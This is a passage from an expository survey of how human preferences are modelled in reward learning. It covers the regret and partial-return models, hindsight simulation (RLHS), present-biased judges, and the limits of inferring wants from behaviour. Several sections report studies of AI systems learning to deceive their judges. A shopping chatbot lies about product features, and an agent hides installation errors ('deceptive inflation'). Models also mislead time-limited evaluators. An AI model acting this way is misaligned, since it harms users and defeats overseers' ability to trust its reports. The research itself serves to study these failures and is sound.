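| Buys a ticket and wins | 998 | 1 | 998 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each action has only one possible outcome, change in expected return is the negative of regret. In that case $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the values of all states except the first and last cancel in the sum. The two scores differ when outcomes depend on chance. Change in expected return includes the lucky buyer's win, while regret is 1 for every buyer.

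All three models make the same predictions when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Their predictions differ when the clips start in different states or stop before the task ends.

### Rewards that the choices leave undetermined

Knox and colleagues also asked what an engineer could learn from unlimited comparisons if people followed each preference model perfectly. They call a model identifiable if such data always determine the reward function, apart from differences that don't change which policies are best. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model can fail to be identifiable in several ways.

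Suppose a system can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble averages 0.5 if the prize is 11, so the system should take it, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, so the system should play safe. In both cases, a person who always picks the higher partial return prefers a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss, so even unlimited data of this kind can't show whether the system should gamble.

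Errors can supply the missing information. Under the exponential rule, a person would mistakenly choose playing safe over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. An engineer would have to infer the best policy from the frequency of these rare errors, and trust that they follow the exponential rule.

If someone judges by regret, their preferences show whether the gamble is worth taking, even if they never make an error. They prefer the gamble to playing safe when the prize is 11, even in clips where the gamble lost, and they prefer playing safe when the prize is 9, even to a win. Judging by change in expected return doesn't distinguish the two cases, because with either prize a win scores above playing safe and a loss scores below it.

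The same failure can occur when chance plays no part. Suppose a system can either fail at once, for a reward of −10, or finish in two steps. If each step has a reward of −4, finishing totals −8 and is better than failing. If each step has a reward of −6, finishing totals −12 and is worse. In both cases, an annotator who compares single steps by their rewards prefers either of the two steps to the failing step. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar example for any fixed clip length.

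Another failure also occurs when choices are noisy. Comparing equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, but that constant can change the best policy in any task whose length can vary. On the grid where each step has a reward of −1, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes each step earn 1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Both reward functions fit comparisons of ongoing clips of the same length equally well, so the fitting procedure may return either.

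Engineers can avoid this problem by making every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem partly explains why this practice is common. Engineers can also include clips in which the task ends early and count the remaining steps as worth 0. If one clip reaches the goal after one step and the other keeps moving for three, adding 2 to the reward for every real step raises the first total by 2 and the second by 6. This shift changes the predicted choice, so engineers can use the data to rule it out.

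If people judge segments by partial return, their preferences between one-step segments don't determine the discount factor. Suppose a system can get a reward of 2 now or a reward of 3 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 2.7 and waiting is better, but with a factor of 0.5 it is worth 1.5 and taking the 2 is better. Discounting doesn't change the reward of a segment's first step, so a one-step segment has the same partial return for every discount factor. This matters for chatbots, whose developers usually treat a whole reply as one step. Regret depends on the discount factor even for one step, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ include later rewards.

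If people judge segments by regret, unlimited comparisons of all segments are provably enough to identify the optimal policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, and no segment can have less, so the zero-regret segments rank highest. They show the optimal actions in every state, which determine the optimal policies. Many reward functions may still fit the comparisons, but they all have the same optimal policies.

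### What the regret model requires of people

These proofs concern which rule would make people's choices most informative, and people may not follow that rule. The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. A novice watching two chess games may be able to tell who captured more pieces, but not who played better. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible when the annotator lacks expertise, and compare it to the common assumption in imitation learning that human demonstrations are close to optimal.

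The model also assumes that people judge a decision without regard to luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and on how the interface collects preferences. Someone who watches a person win the lottery can sensibly say that it went well or that buying the ticket was a bad bet.

The regret model is also harder to fit. Partial return needs only the rewards of the steps in the clip, whereas regret needs the values of states, which depend on the best policy for the reward function. Each time training adjusts the reward function, the best policy and these values may change. The team approximated the values with a prepared collection of policies to avoid solving the task again at every adjustment. Their method was still slower than fitting partial return, and choosing a suitable collection may be difficult in complex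 tasks.

### The delivery game

To find out which rule people follow, the team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the game. Each step cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small bonuses for coins and penalties for roadblocks. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars and told people to maximise the vehicle's financial outcome. After playing practice maps, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

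Because the researchers had chosen the reward function themselves, they could calculate every clip's partial return and regret and compare how well each predicted the choices. They measured this by the average cross-entropy loss on choices held out from fitting, where lower is better:

| Model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted choices only modestly better. A loss of 0.62 corresponds to giving a person's actual choice a typical probability of about 54%, and a loss of 0.57 to about 57%. Neither model explained most of the variation in people's answers.

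The evidence that prospects matter at all is more direct. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the vehicle's position more (a rank correlation of about 0.3). If people judged the clips only by partial return, that correlation should have been close to zero.

The study's design may have favoured the regret model. Participants had practised the game and been told to maximise the final outcome, so they had good reason to think about where a clip leads and could work it out better than newcomers. But the researchers also designed the game so that bad behaviour would be easy to spot and the best route hard to find, which would hurt a model that assumes people recognise the best decisions. Because no action's outcome depended on chance, the results are equally good evidence that people judge by the change in expected return,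 so they can't show whether people were judging decisions or prospects.

The team then hid the true reward, learned reward functions from the choices, and tested the resulting policies. They called a policy near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over acting at random. When trained on about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

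These results include a second round of data, which the researchers chose solely to help the partial return model. Without it, that model performed worse than a policy that acted at random. Regret's advantage in this game therefore came more from depending less on carefully chosen data than from predicting human choices slightly better.

### When engineers read regret as reward

If people don't judge clips by partial return, it is puzzling that systems trained on that assumption work so well. Knox and colleagues offered an explanation in 2023. Both models add up a number for each step and differ only in what the number means. If people choose by regret and an engineer fits the usual model, the fitted number for each step is therefore an estimate of minus its regret. This is known as the optimal advantage:

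$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The engineer has learned how good each action is compared with the best alternative, and mistakes it for a reward.

This mistake can be harmless. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. A system that treats these numbers as rewards can never total more than 0, which it gets by always taking the best action, so the best policies stay the same whatever the discount factor. Learning may even be easier, because the system gets immediate feedback on each decision instead of discovering its consequences later. In the team's simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the advantage than with the true reward.

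The danger comes from errors in the estimate. Adding a constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choices, so training may give the best action a value other than 0. On the grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If training adds 1.5 to both, they become 1.5 and −0.5. A step forward and a step back now earn 1 in total, so a system that treats these numbers as rewards can collect an unlimited total by moving back and forth without reaching the goal.

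Knox and colleagues found that such loops predicted when the mistake mattered. In 1,080 simulated runs, they compared a system that treated the fitted numbers as rewards with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which system would do better. A system that maximises the sum never finishes if that total is positive and always tries to finish if it is negative. Whether either tendency helps or hurts depends on the task.

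Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, pushed the best action's fitted value towards 0 but didn't fully correct it. Taking the highest-scoring action directly avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every action's score doesn't change which is highest, but this approach is justified only if people choose by regret. These simulations used small grids and artificial choices that followed the regret model. They show how partial return could succeed despite being the wrong model, but not that this is why it succeeds in practice. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the usual assumption is safe.

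### Skipping the reward, and dropping the perfect player

The regret model also lets engineers learn a policy without first learning a reward function. Hejna and colleagues derived a method for this, Contrastive Preference Learning, from the regret model in 2023. It avoids recalculating the values of states every time the reward function changes.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, derive an identity that shows why a direct route can exist. With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here of strength $\alpha$, the best policy satisfies

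$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is the advantage, with the penalty included in the values. The left-hand side contains only policies, so engineers can put it into the choice rule and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices.

Cho and colleagues objected in 2025 that relying on the optimal advantage may confuse uncertainty in the environment with the behaviour of the policy that produced the clips. A clip might lead to a bad outcome because of bad luck or because that policy handles the situation badly.

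Regret and change in expected return both judge a position by what the best possible player would achieve from it. In the example with the wall, this makes the car that is about to crash only 1 point worse off than a safe car, since a perfect driver would escape with a scrape. Most people watching would think it was in far more danger. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, from 2024, is closely related to change in expected return but doesn't assume that the values come from the best policy, or that the person knows how the environment works. If a viewer expected an ordinary driver to lose 50 from the same position, the escape would count as a gain of 49 instead of 0. This seems more realistic, but a viewer's mistaken forecasts can then affect the fitted reward.

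### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by getting people to follow the model that engineers had already chosen, rather than by looking for a model that fits people better. Their interventions aim to change how people compare clips without changing what they value.

The experiments used the delivery game again, with control groups that received no intervention. In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret while people compared clips, though nobody told them to use it. In another, people learned to calculate one of the scores and practised choosing by it. In a follow-up, people had the same training but then judged clips from a different game, set in space. The last intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw either "Which path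 has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each rule applied without error, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to steer towards that rule.

| Intervention | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
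| Training in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched people's choices better than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the 2022 finding, though the task was of the same kind. Regret's match with people's choices also had less room to improve, which may be why the last two interventions didn't increase it.

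Showing people the score had a large effect but isn't practical, because calculating the score requires the reward function that engineers are trying to learn. Training is practical, and the effect of training people on partial return carried over to the new game. The researchers suspect that the effect of regret training didn't carry over because the training tired people out. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, people trained on regret averaged 2.4 and those trained on partial return averaged 1.2. Yet people found the rule based on regret closer to their own view of which path was better, rating their agreement with it at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the rule based on partial return.

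The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of choices suggests. The experiments with training and questions had only nine or ten people per group, and each person made about 50 choices. The tests treated those choices as independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the reported significance may be overstated.

The team also tried to separate regret from change in expected return by adding tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. To encourage people to consider where the vehicle ended up, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The match with change in expected return rose slightly, from 67.8% to 69.4%. When they asked about better decision-making, the match with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so it is unclear which of the two rules people follow when luck is involved.

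Making people's choices fit the model better usually led to better learned policies, but not when people were trained to use partial return in the original game. Their choices matched the model well, yet the policies were still poor. The researchers suspected that the data lacked pairs in which one clip ended early, and when they added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind, near-optimal policies became more common. This is the constant-shift problem again, and it means that even people who follow partial return faithfully may not provide enough information to learn the right reward.

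Training also changes what people's answers show. A person who has learned to pick the path with the higher "score so far" is applying a rule, and may privately think the other path is better. In the original game, people trained this way rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that engineers could collect answers under more than one rule and combine them. For example, answers based on partial return would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

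Earlier projects may have inadvertently influenced how people judged behaviour. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw in a clip, which is similar to the question about immediate outcomes. Their contractors may therefore have followed partial return more closely than people would by default.

### Language models and tasks with many steps

Kim and colleagues brought regret to language models with a method called RePO. They argue that when people read part of a solution, they imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. Their version of regret compares the best policy with $\mu$, the policy that actually produced the text. For text $q$ so far and next step $o$,

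$$\text{regret} = V^{\pi^*}(q) - Q^{\mu}(q,o) = -\alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)} - D(\mu,\pi^*)\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) already uses the logarithm term. The additional term $D$ measures how far $\mu$ is likely to depart from the best policy in the rest of the text. A promising step therefore has a higher regret if the model that wrote it tends to depart from that policy afterwards.

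The team trained small language models on about 16,000 artificial comparisons and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares chatbot answers. With a correction for answer length, the larger model won 55% of its comparisons when trained with RePO and 33% when trained with DPO. KTO, a method that borrows loss aversion from prospect theory, reached 52% and beat RePO on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard. RePO also outperformed DPO on most of the mathematics benchmarks.

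These results show that the training method is useful, but they provide little evidence about how people judge behaviour. The mathematics comparisons paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and AI systems scored the chat benchmarks. A better training objective could produce the same gains even if human annotators paid no attention to regret.

Kim and colleagues also removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added comparisons that marked the shortened versions as worse. With the smaller model, this raised DPO's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. They conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for completed solutions. They describe this preference as typical of human judgement, but the experiment didn't test whether people share it.

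For a single question and answer, the choice between the partial-return and regret models hardly matters. Both replies start from the same prompt, so if the conversation ends there, the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. If the conversation continues, the predicted choice under partial return still depends only on the rewards of the two replies, $r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2)$. Under regret, it depends on $Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2)$, which also includes the reward expected after each reply if the assistant acts optimally from then on. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a trip without mentioning a date. Asking for the date is a small nuisance with a reward of −1, but it allows a good booking worth 10. Guessing is worth 3 and ends the task. A person who judges by partial return prefers the guess by 4 points, while one who judges by regret prefers the question by 6.

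Chatbot training usually ignores later turns. If annotators judge by regret, this does no harm, as Knox and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, because the score already takes the future into account. Problems arise when engineers add up scores over a whole conversation or a long task. Suppose the reward model gives every good reply a score of 1. A conversation that needs five replies then totals 5, and one that needs a single reply totals 1, so training favours longer conversations. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change the predicted choices between replies, but the totals become −5 and −1, so training now favours finishing as soon as possible.

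## Judges who are short-sighted or see only part of what happened

The regret model assumes that people know where a clip leads and weigh the consequences properly. Suppose a travel assistant offers someone a cheap flight that lands at midnight before an important meeting. The traveller may know how tired they will be but give too much weight to the immediate saving. They may not realise that the connection is too short to catch. Or the assistant may have left out the baggage fee, so they compare the wrong price. In each case, the traveller chooses the cheap flight and may later wish they hadn't, but the three errors need different remedies.

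### Wanting things now

Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards exponentially, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor $\gamma$. Present-biased discounting gives extra weight to immediate rewards. In a simple version, an immediate reward counts in full and every later reward counts half, whether it comes tomorrow or next month.

Suppose someone values a reward at half its size, whether it comes in one day or two. Offered 2 today or 3 tomorrow, they take the 2, because the 3 is worth only 1.5 to them. If they are asked a day earlier, both rewards are in the future and worth 1 and 1.5, so they prefer the 3.

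No exponentially discounted reward can produce both choices. If the two options have rewards $a$ and $b$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, choosing the earlier one today requires $a > \gamma b$. Choosing the later one a day in advance requires $\gamma a < \gamma^2 b$, which for any positive $\gamma$ simplifies to $a < \gamma b$ and contradicts the first condition.

If an engineer fits one reward anyway, the result depends on when people answered. Under the exponential choice rule, this person picks the earlier option 62% of the time when it is available today and 38% of the time when asked a day ahead. If half the questions are of each kind, an undiscounted fit gives both options the same reward. If nine in ten questions concern today, it rates the earlier, smaller option 0.4 higher. Collecting more answers in the same proportions only makes that estimate more precise.

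Short-sightedness probably matters less for annotators who watch a robot than for users who rate their own assistants, because the annotators don't receive the robot's rewards. It also matters when engineers infer what people want from what they do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) studied this problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The preference flips when the smaller sum is nine days away.

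People with this bias may or may not anticipate it. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do now, while a sophisticated planner predicts their future choices correctly. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, viewed from $d$ steps earlier, as

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

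where $U$ is the undiscounted utility, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the planner expects to take there. The naive planner predicts $a'$ using delay $d+1$. The sophisticated planner uses delay 0, because by then the choice will be immediate.

In their example, Alice and Beth both set out for a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. To apply the simpler halving rule, suppose a doughnut gives 6 at once and −4 later, while the café meal gives 4 later. From home, the doughnut is worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1 and the café 4/2 = 2, so both women prefer the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and the café is still worth 2. Alice, who is naive, takes the short route and eats the doughnut. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows she would do the same on that route, so she takes a detour. The extra walking subtracts 1, but from home the café meal is still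 worth (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 to her, more than the doughnut's 1.

The café is worth twice as much as the doughnut when every effect is counted in full. But Alice goes to the doughnut shop every time, so each outing an engineer records makes it seem more certain that the doughnut is worth more.

Evans and colleagues also gave their model three outings by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. But 59% is far from decisive, and other explanations fit the routes too, since Beth might like long walks. When 120 people rated explanations for the two routes, they favoured the explanation that Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it, but they had already seen outings that suggested a preference for the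 café.

### Not foreseeing the consequences

Patient people can also approve of mistakes, because they have to guess what will follow. Kim and colleagues suppose that people judge an unfinished solution by the ending they imagine. If so, an optimist and a pessimist could rank the same two beginnings in opposite orders. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) objects that collecting feedback during the interaction trains systems to win immediate approval, and that this approval can be misleading when the consequences come later.

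Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the assistant's own words shape the guess. They distinguish two values of a conversation that leaves the user in state of mind $z$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here $EU(s,z)$ is the utility the user can expect if the world is in state $s$. The foresight value averages it over the user's beliefs $b$, which the assistant can influence. The hindsight value averages it over a separate model of the world, $P^W$, which doesn't take the conversation as input.

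Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none on offer has it. Liang and colleagues score buying the cheapest suitable product as 1, buying an unsuitable one as −1, and buying nothing as 0. If the shopper is falsely told that one set has 8K resolution, they expect a score of 1, while the honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0. Under the exponential rule, shoppers who rate the conversation immediately prefer the lie 73% of the time, and the reward fitted to their ratings is 1 point higher for the lie than for the honest answer. Collecting more immediate ratings gives the same result. Shoppers who rate the conversation after the television arrives, when the purchase has turned out to be worth −1, prefer the lie only 27% of the time.

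The team's remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. They tested it on chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see a table of each option's features, but the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcomes, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while the customer's actual utility fell below zero. Training on feedback given after a simulated outcome raised both.

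The researchers then tested two of the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people, using ten scenarios. Participants received a requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
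|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so an engineer relying on them would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with what the customer gained.

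This is good evidence that immediate satisfaction can be a poor guide to benefit, though people were involved only in testing the chatbots, and a language model supplied all the training feedback. The task also suits hindsight unusually well, since the shopper has one stated requirement and the outcome either meets it or doesn't. Career advice would need a simulator that can predict careers. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator don't give the assistant an incentive to mislead, because its answers can't change those errors. But the errors can still make bad advice look good.

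Comparing single outcomes also gives too little weight to rare disasters. Suppose a shortcut gains a user 0.5 every time but loses them 1,000 once in a thousand uses. On average the user loses 0.5. A judge who sees one outcome at a time nearly always sees the small gain, and under the exponential rule prefers the shortcut 62% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore 0.5 higher for taking the shortcut than for not taking it, even with unlimited data. Showing the judge many outcomes of the shortcut at once would help.

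### Not seeing everything

Sometimes the judge can't see what has happened. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching the video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle the hand seemed to be holding it.

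Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave this problem a formal model. The agent produces a sequence of states $\vec s$ with a true return $G(\vec s)$, but the annotator sees only observations $\vec o$ and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about what happened. The annotator scores the observations by the average return under that belief, and chooses by the exponential rule:

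$$P(\vec o \succ \vec o\,') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid \vec o)}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid \vec o\,')}[G]\big)\Big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the annotator picks the higher score. Standard RLHF treats these choices as comparisons of what actually happened. If each sequence of states always produces the same observations, then with unlimited data it learns how good each sequence looks to the annotator.

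In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software, including a package called CUDA, and the annotator reads a log. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try with error messages switched off. The following numbers are made up. Half of all attempts succeed, for a return of 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user also loses the error message. Skipping is worth 0. Skipping and a hidden failure leave identical logs, with no mention of CUDA. An annotator who sees this log believes there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure, so they score it at 0.25 × −6 = −1.5.

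| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1.5 |
| Tries, with errors shown | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0 | 2.25 |

Training picks the last policy, although the second is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the learned policy makes the annotator overestimate its return more than the best policy does, and so scores higher. A more suspicious annotator would prevent this. In this example, training no longer favors hiding errors once the annotator thinks a silent log means a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time.

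Annotators can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a distrustful annotator assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print long logs that the annotator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan next week's. They prove that, when observations are deterministic, any policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

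In the model, the annotator's beliefs stay the same as the agent changes. A real annotator might discover that the agent always hides its errors, and start to take silence as a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, but they call that case unrealistic.

If engineers know what annotators believe, they can account for those beliefs when fitting the reward, but the comparisons still may not determine it. In the CUDA example, comparisons show that a silent log is worth −1.5 to the annotator. The true values, −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for skipping, produce that average, but so do 6 and −4. The second pair of values would make a hidden failure as good as a success, so the agent should always hide errors. Both pairs predict the same choice between any two logs, so more comparisons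 can't show which pair is correct.

Lang and colleagues tried the approach in four small simulations. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the version that accounted for the judges' beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't determine the best policy there either.

Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. An engineer who knows the annotator believed the hand grasped the ball can count positive feedback in favour of grasping, not of hovering in front of the ball. The method needs annotators' beliefs to vary enough. If every clip that seems to show a grasp also seems to show a smooth movement, the engineer can't tell from the feedback which of the two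 they value. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

### Judging against the clock

A judge can also have all the evidence but too little time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people made mistakes when their time was limited. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged outputs from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the question-answering task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general chatbot votes.

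| Task | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. With the specialised reward model, people did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain this. Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote.

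The study became well known as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. The training software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could judge correctness only by how an answer sounded. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the missing information as a realistic limit on human judges, though the original paper doesn't mention it.

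Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original. When they kept the other changes but removed the passage information again, accuracy barely rose above chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other versions, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

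The error rates still show that people given three minutes to judge an answer can accept a persuasive wrong one. They are much weaker evidence that normal RLHF produces such answers, or of how often it does.

### Better judgements, same score

Defenders of scalar rewards can reply that these are faults in the judgements. If people get more time, better tools or a look at the consequences, engineers can fit the same kind of reward to their better answers.

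Several of these experiments support the reply. Liang and colleagues kept the usual training methods and changed only what the judge knew. Chandna and colleagues still trained on a single score, but when they restored the passages, the model answered 72% of questions correctly instead of learning almost nothing. The judge there was a reward model, but the result shows how much access to the evidence can matter. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

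The evidence for simply giving judges more time is less direct. Wen and colleagues never varied their time limits, so their study can't show how much an extra ten minutes would have helped. The correct answers to their reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a limit, which suggests that careful checking works but takes much more labour. Lang and colleagues mention the compromise of combining a few judgements based on full information with many that take less effort. Software that criticises answers or writes tests might also help, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such tools hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

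All these remedies need a way to find out what is true. Outcomes, passages and program tests provide one here, but a judge has no such check when assessing a proof that nobody can follow.

More information also wouldn't help the traveller who knew how tired they would be, or Alice at the shop door, though asking them earlier might. Under the halving rule, people answer consistently when every reward is still in the future, so one scalar reward can represent all of those answers. But an engineer who uses only those answers gives more weight to what Alice wants at home than to what she wants at the shop door, and Alice's choices alone don't justify this.

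## Whether wants can be told apart from mistakes

Alice ends up at the doughnut shop every time, but her behaviour alone can't establish whether she wants the doughnut or really wants the café and lapses. People's actions depend both on what they want and on how they act on those wants, and an engineer observes only the actions. Someone who wants a doughnut and plans well takes the same route as someone who wants the café but gives in at the doughnut shop's door.

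Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can separate a person's wants from their mistakes. They represent the wants as a reward function $R$ and use a planner $p$ to turn $R$ into a policy, which describes how the person behaves. If $\pi$ is the person's actual policy, any pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$ is a possible explanation of their behaviour.

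### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose someone who is offered a biscuit or an apple always takes the biscuit. At least three pairs explain this:

| Explanation | Reward for biscuit | Reward for apple | How the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the biscuit whatever the rewards are |

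The three explanations lead to the same prediction but imply different ways to help. An assistant sent to fetch a snack should bring the maximiser a biscuit and the minimiser an apple, while either will do for the creature of habit.

The same recipe works for behaviour of any complexity. A person perfectly maximises a reward function that gives 1 to whatever they do in each situation and 0 to everything else, and perfectly minimises the same function with its signs reversed. A planner that acts from habit ignores rewards, so it behaves the same way under every reward function, including one that gives 1 to the apple. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every possible behaviour.

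Hedging can reduce an assistant's worst-case loss but not eliminate it. If rewards range from −1 to 1, an assistant loses the maximum of 2 when it brings an apple to someone who rates the biscuit 1 and the apple −1. Choosing by coin toss limits the average loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a general theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

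More data can't help tell wants apart from mistakes, because the argument already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. That includes what the person would say if asked what they wanted, since answering a question is also an action. Earlier gaps in what choices reveal did have remedies. For example, Knox and colleagues could rule out a constant shift in the rewards by adding clips that end early.

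### Why simplicity doesn't help

Unlimited explanations can fit the same behaviour, including the seemingly absurd one that a person flawlessly pursues the opposite of everything they want. Scientists normally prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity favours the wrong ones here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

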